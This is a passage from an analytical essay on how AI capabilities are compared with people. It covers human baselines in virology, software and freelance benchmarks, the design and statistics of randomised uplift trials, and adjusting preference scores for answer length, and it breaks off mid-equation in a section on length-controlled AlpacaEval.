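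Equivalent conditions for humans and models seem better for comparing competence, provided that researchers decide on them before seeing the results. They are less suitable for predicting what would happen in a workplace, where humans and models should each have whatever they would normally have. Three widely used baselines show how much these choices affect what a score means.

### The virologists

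The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, knowledge that could help with both medicine and weapons. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% on the 107 of its 279 questions that need no images. A developer that tests a model only on those questions has to compare the model's score with this figure, since the images may make the other questions easier or harder for people.

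Each expert also answered only their own subset of the questions, whereas a model answers all of them. If the subsets match the experts' specialties, 21.1% is roughly what virologists score in their own areas. They would presumably do worse on the whole test, which would make this baseline more demanding than an average virologist's score on every question. The human and model averages may also cover different mixes of questions. Comparing the model with each expert on that expert's own questions would remove this confounder.

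Although individual experts scored low, the people who wrote and reviewed the questions had to agree on an answer key, so their pooled score is close to 100% by construction. A model that scored 40% would almost double the individual experts' score and still get most questions wrong. The individual score is the relevant baseline for someone worried about a group that could otherwise consult only one virologist, but a claim that the model knows more than the field would need the pooled score.

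### The programmers

METR uses human work as a measuring scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They estimate it by fitting this curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

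Here t is how long people took on the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which equals one half when t = h. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Any error in t carries over into h.

The 170 tasks range from one-second decisions to projects of many hours. METR's employees timed the shortest ones. For the rest, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, except for 21 tasks whose times the researchers estimated. These baseliners had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended leading universities. On most of the longer tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

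Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues drop the failures and use the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third, who would have needed 16, gives up. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.8 hours, but with the third person's 16 hours it would be 5.0. A model that solves the task is therefore credited with a 2.8-hour task instead of a 5-hour one, so dropping failures makes models look less capable. Seven research tasks are exceptions. Each counts as eight hours, and the model has to match the average score of people who spent about that long.

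Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias but accept it because many people seemed to fail for lack of the right expertise or out of boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or quit early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Counting those failures would make the results depend on the pay scheme as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

The choice still makes the scale easy to misread. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the baseliners' own horizon by the method used for models, which counts failures. It was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low and not directly comparable with a model's, so o3's longer horizon doesn't establish that it had overtaken the baseliners. But the figure does show that a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily match a professional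 who has two hours, because that professional may well fail.

Familiarity with the code makes an even larger difference. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a handful of real problems from one of METR's code repositories and compared them with the people who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions were acceptable. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a horizon of 110 minutes measured against newcomers would be 6 to 22 minutes measured against people who knew the code. A company should therefore interpret the same score differently depending on whether it wants to replace newly hired contractors or senior maintainers.

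These problems affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time were five times too long, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would still be about seven months. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. An error that varies with task length is more serious because it also changes the doubling time. Humans fail more often on long tasks, so the times for those tasks are probably the most understated, and progress may have been faster than the measured trend.

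Another objection is that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some simple spatial tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, and that AI can very quickly do some tasks that would take people extremely long.

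*BRIDGE* (2026) objects to the cost of the method, which needs a new human study for every benchmark. It proposes estimating difficulty from model performance and then converting the result to human time. This would save money, but the conversion still depends on an existing set of human times, including any effects that pay and unfamiliarity had on them.

### The freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) compares AI agents' work with paid freelance work. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there. They bought samples of the freelancers' past work for about $41 each, added a few projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking them. The projects include animation, architecture and product design. The freelancers reported that the projects had originally cost $633 and taken 29 hours on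 average, although half took less than 11.5 hours.

Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to forgive minor flaws in the agent's work if the human work had similar ones.

The human baseline is one completed professional job per project, and it scores 100% by definition. It includes only successes, because a freelancer who missed the deadline or whose client rejected the work would have had no finished project to sell, and the researchers then removed unsuitable samples. A typical freelancer starting the same project today might not match this baseline.

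The choice of projects also affects the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. If writing were 20% of the market, and an agent could do 80% of it acceptably but only 16% of everything else, the agent's success rate would be about 29% across the whole market but 16% on the index. The researchers also left out work that requires teamwork or talking to clients, where agents might do worse, so the index could understate or overstate how well agents do remote work in general.

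The agents' working conditions have changed a great deal since the original tests, in which the best agent reached 2.5%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, thought this score probably understated what the models could do, because the agents had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software. About 18% of the agents' submissions had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. A client would be right to reject these submissions, but the faults are weak evidence about an agent's design skill.

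The index's makers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and extended the time limit, but that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. In the Center for AI Safety's later *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the newer model scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

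The human work stayed the same throughout, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% reflects both better models and better working conditions. Running an old model under the new conditions would help separate the two. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. If the roughly 240 projects were a random sample of such work, a 95% interval around 41.3% would run from about 35% to 48%, narrow enough that the newest model would still lead.

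Brand and Burnham also question how much can be learned about whole jobs from the index, because each project comes with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and the agent never has to ask a client what they want. They expect that as scores rise, people will delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking. They are less worried about the self-reported hours, which could be biased but correlate well with what the freelancers earned.

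Those hours provide a test of METR's approach outside software. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken and found that agents did no worse on the longer ones. Agents could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes on some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. Human time may be a reasonable scale for programming tasks but a poor one for a mixture of occupations.

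An automation rate of 41.3% is also hard to interpret without knowing what a second freelancer would score. Because ties count as successes, an equally skilled freelancer could score well above 50%, though the score might be lower here because the reference work had already passed a selection process. Researchers could measure this by commissioning new freelancers for a sample of the projects and having the same evaluators judge their work, mixed in with the agents'.

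## Uplift trials and what randomisation leaves open

Uplift trials avoid many of these problems with human baselines because both groups are people doing the same task, and researchers choose at random who gets the model. But participants still decide whether to enrol, keep attending and follow the rules, and researchers decide how to mark the results.

### What random assignment guarantees

Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance differences, so the difference between their average results estimates the effect of giving participants access to a chatbot. This differs from the effect of using the chatbot if some people ignore it. The estimate applies only to people who were willing to join, and others may respond differently. It also holds only if the researchers get a result for everyone they randomised and measure it the same way in both groups. If people drop out, or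 graders are more generous to one group, the comparison may be little better than one in which people chose whether to use AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with non-pathogenic materials. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

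The primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

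The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true ratio with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold) from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the benefit was probably modest and that an effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely. People with AI also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than a primary outcome, because the researchers decided to combine the tasks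 after seeing how few people had finished.

Randomisation left some differences between the groups. In the AI group, 12 people had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the control group. The groups were alike on most other measures, and some imbalance is normal when researchers compare dozens of characteristics. The groups also worked in separate spaces, which randomising people does not control for, so any effect of the space would look like an effect of AI.

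The results for single tasks are harder to interpret. Participants chose which tasks to work on, but had to pass one core task before starting another. If AI helped weaker participants pass the first task, a comparison of only those who reached the second would include more weak participants from the AI group. Hong and colleagues avoid this by counting everyone in both groups, but their figure for the second task therefore includes the effect of any help AI gave with the first.

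### Dropping the people who stopped attending

The groups differed most clearly in cell culture, the work of keeping living cells healthy and growing. Hong and colleagues analysed the cell culture results for everyone they had randomised, and again for the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

| People included | Success with models | Success without models | Gap | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
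| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 14 points | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17 points | 0.025 |

P is the probability of a gap at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05, so the result for regular attenders is significant and the result for everyone is not. (These tests look only for a benefit. Tests that also allowed for harm would roughly double both values.)

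But attendance comes after assignment, so access to a model may affect it. Selecting on attendance can then cause post-treatment bias, as selecting on political interest did in the civics class.

Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 60 would succeed and 40 would fail with or without AI. In the AI group, 20 of the 40 who would fail soon learn from the chatbot how much work lies ahead and stop coming. In the control group, only 5 of the 40 do. Among everyone randomised, the success rate is 60% in both groups, which correctly shows no effect. Among regular attenders, it is 75% (60 of 80) with AI and 63% (60 of 95) without, a 12-point gap due entirely to the difference in who stayed.

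There is little sign that this happened at Active Site. The second analysis drops 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the control group, including two from each who had succeeded at cell culture. The remaining groups were also similar in age and experience. Still, groups can lose similar numbers of people for different reasons. If the models frustrated weak participants while working without AI bored strong ones, the remaining groups would differ in ability.

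P fell because 21 of the 25 people dropped had failed the task, and removing similar numbers of failures from each group widens the gap between their success rates. The second analysis therefore does not independently confirm the first. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). That analysis has a similar weakness because, although it included everyone, it assumed that those who left would have progressed like those who stayed.

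Regular attenders still matter, because a determined attacker may be less likely to give up than a student with other summer plans. The ideal comparison would include only people who would have kept attending in either group, but attendance records show only what each person did in their assigned group.

### Controls who use AI anyway

Contamination occurs when people in the control group get the treatment. Suppose that using AI raises anyone's chance of success from 20% to 40%. Everyone given access uses it, but a quarter of the controls secretly use it too. The controls' success rate is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%, and the measured gap is 15 points instead of 20.

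If researchers know how many people used AI, they can correct for this:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share using AI with access − share using AI without access)

Here that gives 15 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 20 points. The correction assumes that group assignment affects results only by changing whether people use AI. The corrected estimate applies only to people whose AI use depended on their group, not to controls who would have used AI in either group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing everyone by assigned group as the main analysis and using this kind of estimate as a check.

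At Active Site, the researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and on the network. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 controls admitted using them occasionally, and excluding these participants did not change the conclusions. This is reassuring, but people may not admit to breaking rules, and excluding those who do is another form of selection after assignment.

A control group without AI is also becoming harder to interpret. Active Site had to block the AI summaries in search results. A trial that blocks them measures a chatbot's benefit over search as it used to be, which is better for estimating how much AI has changed what novices can do. A trial that allowed them would measure the benefit over search as it now exists, which is better for predicting the effect of a company releasing one more chatbot.

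### Alternation, new models and an odds ratio

A much more positive result comes from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight biology benchmarks to answer at a computer. People with models did better than people with only the internet on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet-only group.

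Only part of the study used random assignment. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to one condition, usually for a single coding task. The other ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered the questions in the remaining six benchmarks, alternating between working with and without models.

Alternation lets each person serve as their own comparison, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But participants can predict which condition comes next. Someone who knows that the next question will be without AI may choose an easier one or put in less effort. Participants may also carry what a model taught them into the questions without AI, which would make the measured benefit too small. Zhang and colleagues limited the choice of questions by sending people to whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks. A random order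 would have made the conditions unpredictable with little extra effort. These flaws seem too small to explain a gap between 5.1% and 27.7%, but a sample of ten people is weak evidence for a claim about novices in general.

The treatment also changed during the study, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through and the researchers made it available. Only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results. Active Site added GPT-5 to its own study with about two weeks left. Keeping the original models would give a cleaner comparison, but participants would no longer be using the same models as real users. Researchers who add models can record who used which model and when, then check whether the results shifted.

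Zhang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate". The figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. This agrees with the study's adjusted figures, in which accuracy rises from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high.

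The two ratios are fairly close here because accuracy was low. If the controls had scored 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised accuracy to 81%, which is 1.6 times as high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, repeats the misreading by listing the result as a 4.16-fold "accuracy uplift".

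### Ninety minutes for novices, thirty for experts

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which they had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 31.0%.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. The novices had AI and up to an hour and a half, at least three times the experts' limit. Nobody was randomly assigned to be a novice or an expert. The comparison between the two groups is therefore a human baseline added to an uplift trial, and it has the same weaknesses as other human baselines.

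Novices without models had the same 90 minutes and scored 5.1%, so the extra time alone did not make novices good at the task. But an expert might gain far more from another hour than a novice does. On the test about human pathogens, novices with models improved as they kept working, so an equal time limit would probably have reduced their lead. The researchers asked for a best guess every 30 minutes, and comparing the novices' first guesses with the experts' answers would be a fairer test. On the fourth benchmark, which covers molecular biology, the experts outscored the novices by 32.5% to 25.3% despite having less time.

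The unequal time limits are reasonable for some purposes. Someone planning an attack has longer than half an hour, so it matters that a patient novice with AI can match the answers an expert gives quickly. The results do not show, however, that the novice has become better than the expert.

On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices who could consult them. A model's benchmark score can therefore greatly overstate how much it helps someone who doesn't know when to trust it.

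### Marks for fluent writing

Random assignment can't correct a biased marking scheme. Suppose novices write plans that deserve 4 marks out of 10 with or without a model, but graders add a mark for the model's polished wording. The trial will show a 25% improvement in plans that are no more likely to work. A larger trial would only estimate this misleading effect more precisely, because the polish comes from the treatment.

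*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity". In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with models wrote about 38 more words on average in free-text responses and used more step-by-step lists, but their writing was slightly less clear. These differences could not raise scores on the multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key, but in a trial that relied on essays they could influence graders and reveal who had used AI.

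The guidelines recommend giving both groups' work to graders who don't know which group it came from, using the same marking criteria, and checking that the graders agree. Hong and colleagues went further by measuring physical results, mostly with instruments. Couriers collected the two groups' samples and mixed them together before staff tested them. The researchers lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial, but they did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

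Keeping the criteria identical can be difficult. On one long problem, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version for people. They marked people's answers to that part on seven criteria and the models' answers on ten. Both groups of novices had the same incomplete instructions, so the comparison between them remained fair, but the comparison between novices and models working alone was no longer fair.

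### Developers who refuse to work without AI

Withheld tasks and refusals caused more problems in METR's experiments with software developers. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first experiment, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers' tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI made developers faster.

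METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI helped. Some developers would not take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

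Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take 10 hours each by hand and 9 hours with AI. The other four take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 140 hours by hand and 62 with AI, a saving of 56%. If the developer submits only the first six, the estimated saving will be 10%. That estimate is correct for the submitted tasks, because they are still randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, but it leaves out the tasks for which AI is most useful.

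Abandoning tasks after assignment is worse, because it biases the comparison even for the tasks submitted. Suppose AI halves the time every task takes, and half of a developer's tasks take 4 hours by hand and half take 20. The averages should be 12 hours without AI and 6 with it. But if the developer never finishes a 20-hour task when AI is forbidden, the average completed task without AI takes only 4 hours. Comparing the averages for completed tasks would then suggest that AI makes work take 50% longer. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

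METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial, though these seem to have been a minority. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running and struggled to report how long each task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with AI, such as more tests or documentation, which completion time doesn't measure.

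The change from 19% slower to 18% faster therefore doesn't measure how much AI tools improved in between. The developers who returned chose to do so, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks for lower pay. METR does believe developers were getting more from AI by early 2026, but it bases this mainly on what participants told it.

The possible remedies have drawbacks. METR could assign fixed tasks so that developers couldn't withhold any, but the tasks would no longer be a sample of their real work. It could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each worked entirely with or without AI, but more people would refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise because developers differ so much. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to agree to work without AI.

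With questionnaires, nobody would have to give up AI, but people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. In Active Site's trial, the control group became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while the group with models became less convinced that models had helped.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised comparison in which five of its co-authors tried to reproduce the computational results of 20 papers, with and without an AI agent. They worked faster and recovered better from obstacles with the agent, and the estimated benefit was statistically significant. Co-authors are less likely than hired developers to refuse tasks, but they know what the study is about and may unintentionally work harder in one condition. The researchers published logs of the sessions so that others can look for signs of this. They had no answer key,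 so they couldn't determine whether the faster reproductions were also correct.

### Guidelines for future trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 recommendations, many of which address these problems. Researchers should measure participants' skill and their experience with AI before assigning anyone to a group. They should register the main outcome and the rules for excluding people, so they can't later choose whichever analysis looks best. During the trial, they should monitor AI use and dropout in each group. Both groups should have the same interface apart from the AI, since a better layout could help people by itself.

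A claim about a trial should name the people, the task, the kind of AI access, what the comparison group had, the period, and the effect size with its uncertainty interval. A claim about the Active Site trial would describe novices around Boston who had either mid-2025 models plus the internet or the internet alone for eight weeks. The claim that novices with AI outperform experts doesn't fit this form, because experts were not one of the assigned groups.

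The guidelines' most demanding recommendation is a threshold of P < 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. They suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better estimate. A trial would need roughly 170 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the stricter threshold. Active Site's trial, the largest of its kind, had about 77 people in each group, and none of its results for cell culture would meet that threshold.

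Stricter standards would reduce false alarms, but in safety research a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm. A company that treats any result with a p-value above 0.005 as no effect could overlook a real risk. The guidelines partly avoid this by asking researchers to report effect sizes and describe the strength of evidence in degrees. They state that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

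For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people who run such trials what difficulties they face. Models change during a study, participants differ widely in how well they use AI, and people in ordinary settings can easily get around restrictions. The solutions they collected include shared libraries of standard tasks and infrastructure that tracks model versions. Standard tasks would make trials easier to compare and leave participants less freedom to pick their own, but widely known tasks may end up in models' training data.

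### Description instead of statistical power

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that large trials are the right goal. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five, one with ChatGPT o1 and one without. Three people with the model and one without it completed a multi-day task on the first attempt. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without.

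Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". They think people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather watch closely and record what kinds of mistakes people make at each stage. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Unlike a success rate, an observation like this explains why help fails and suggests where a safeguard might work.

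The objection about variation is less convincing. Differences between people are the reason to use large random groups, where those differences tend to even out. Without a reliable comparison, observers may also blame AI for confusion that novices would have experienced anyway. A regulator can't learn from descriptions of ten people whether a model doubles the number of people who can complete a dangerous task.

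Observation can also interfere with the outcome. Staff at Los Alamos offered advice to participants who were stuck, and sometimes helped them write a prompt. This let the researchers see more of the process, but if people without AI got stuck more often, they would have received more help, which would hide part of the model's benefit. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues caution against taking the controls' success rate at face value.

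Some of their design advice would improve large trials too. They recommend letting everyone attempt each stage of a task, even after failing the previous one. This would have let Active Site compare the groups at every stage without selecting for people who had passed the one before. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for improvement. This is riskier, because a task can be too hard for both groups, as Active Site's task sequence was. Only nine of 153 people succeeded, so Active Site learned little from its primary outcome.

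Both sides agree that nobody can run a large trial for every new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large, rigorous studies to find where AI helps people, then using the results to build benchmarks that developers can run quickly. Developers would have to repeat the human studies from time to time, because a benchmark based on the mistakes of novices in 2025 may not predict how much a later model helps people with years of practice using AI.

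## Adjusting preference scores for length and formatting

Researchers running an uplift trial decide who gets the model, but in most preference tests they start with two finished texts, one much longer than the other, and can only try to correct for length afterwards. Leaderboards that rank language models have standard methods for this, but these were designed to compare models with each other. Comparisons with people show the difficulties these methods would face.

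### ChatGPT and the physicians on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison, but it tested GPT-3.5 and is now mostly of historical interest. The study took 195 questions at random from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and put each one to ChatGPT. Three health professionals then compared each ChatGPT answer with the physician's, without knowing which was which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians'.

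To see whether length mattered, Ayers and colleagues repeated the comparison on the questions that had drawn longer answers from physicians.

| Physician answers included | Evaluations favouring ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| All | 78.6% |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% |

These figures imply that ChatGPT won about 86% of the time against the shorter half of the physicians' answers and about 81% against the next quarter. Most of the decline therefore comes from the longest quarter. But physicians who write more may also know more or try harder, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of length alone. The answers compared in the last row also still differ in length. The longest quarter of the physicians' answers starts at 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's had at least 168.

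Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluators were co-authors of the study and could have mistaken length for empathy. A published letter, *Machine-Made Empathy?*, argues that answering on Reddit may have affected how much empathy the physicians expressed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, Martyn Thomas, a professor of IT, pointed out that neither the physicians nor the chatbot had the patient's medical history. A volunteer on a forum also has little reason to write 200 words. If haste made the physicians' answers both shorter and worse, adjusting for length would not show how well they could answer in a clinic.

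A different set of human answers can remove the gap without any adjustment. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, which covers inflammatory bowel disease, evaluators chose ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of 1,578 evaluations. They rated 69.4% of the doctors' answers good or very good, whereas the evaluators in the Reddit study gave the physicians' answers that rating 22.1% of the time.

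At least some of ChatGPT's extra words seem to have been useful. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the Reddit comparison with online participants and also coded what the answers contained. ChatGPT's answers had more medical and emotional information, more validation of the patient's feelings and more encouragement to follow up. Adjusting for length would also remove part of the effect of this content.

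### Med-PaLM 2 and the therapists

Haste is less likely to explain the results of Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), the physicians who wrote the human answers had reference materials and no time limit. Other physicians compared the answers to 1,066 questions on nine criteria and favoured the model on eight. On a smaller set of 140 questions, the median answer length was 794 characters for the model and 337.5 for the physicians. Singhal and colleagues caution that the extra length may have contributed to the model's ratings.

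The results partly fit that suspicion. A longer answer is less likely to leave out important information, which was one of the criteria. It is also likely to contain more inaccurate or irrelevant material, the only criterion on which the model did worse. Length bears less directly on the other criteria, such as reasoning and agreement with medical consensus.

Two comparisons with therapists had similar differences in length. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions that therapists had answered online and collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The 150 members of the public who took part rated each model above the therapists on clarity, support, respect, relevance and overall liking, and 23 licensed therapists generally agreed. Wang and colleagues did not adjust the ratings for length, but they did measure the difference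 with the rank-biserial correlation:

r = P(model's answer is longer) − P(therapist's answer is longer)

The effect size for the difference in length was 0.96 for ChatGPT, 0.95 for Llama and 0.66 for Gemini. This means that a randomly chosen ChatGPT or Llama answer would be longer than a randomly chosen therapist answer about 98% of the time, and a Gemini answer 83% of the time. Gemini still beat the therapists, which is some evidence that length did not fully explain the result.

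In the other study, *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) had 13 therapists, who knew they were competing with ChatGPT, respond to 18 descriptions of couples in therapy. The researchers chose the best human response to each description by vote, and also chose the best of several ChatGPT responses. A panel of 830 people gave ChatGPT's responses an average of 27.7 on a scale from 5 to 35, and the therapists' 26.1. ChatGPT's responses were 1.91 times as long as the therapists'.

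Hatch and colleagues adjusted scores from a language-analysis program instead of the panel's ratings. Before the adjustment, ChatGPT's responses scored 0.75 standard deviations higher for empathy. After controlling for length and the numbers of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns, the gap was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.73 to 1.18. The interval includes both zero and gaps larger than the original one. There were only 36 texts, and longer texts have more of every part of speech, so the data could hardly separate the effects of these six overlapping features from the effect of authorship.

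Combining more studies does not necessarily remove the effect of length. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reports an average empathy advantage of about one standard deviation for AI answers. If the AI answers were longer in most of the studies, that average would include any advantage they gained from length.

### The Bradley-Terry model

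The standard adjustments build on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses into ratings. Each competitor i has a strength βᵢ, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ)

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), the same logistic function that METR uses for time horizons. Under this formula, odds multiply, so if judges prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. A leaderboard can therefore rank two models that no judge has compared directly, provided that preferences follow this rule.

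Researchers estimate the strengths with a logistic regression that has one column per competitor. In each row, the column for the first competitor contains 1, the column for the second contains −1, and the rest contain 0. With only one human baseline and one model, the regression estimates a single difference in strength, which is the logarithm of the odds of winning and so gives the same information as the win rate. For example, ChatGPT's 78.6% win rate against the physicians corresponds to odds of 3.67 and a difference in strength of 1.30.

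The model becomes more useful when researchers add a term for how the two answers differ:

P(model wins) = σ(β_model − β_human + λz)

The variable z measures the difference in length, and λ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. If z is zero when the answers are equally long, β_model − β_human gives the model's advantage at equal length, which is an estimate of the controlled direct effect.

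### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard that uses no human answers or judges. The tested model m and a baseline model b, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. Another copy of GPT-4 Turbo compares each pair of answers and gives a probability that m's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

To correct it for length, Dubois and colleagues fit this equation to the judge's preferences:

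P(m wins) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ)

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the two models, whatever the instruction.
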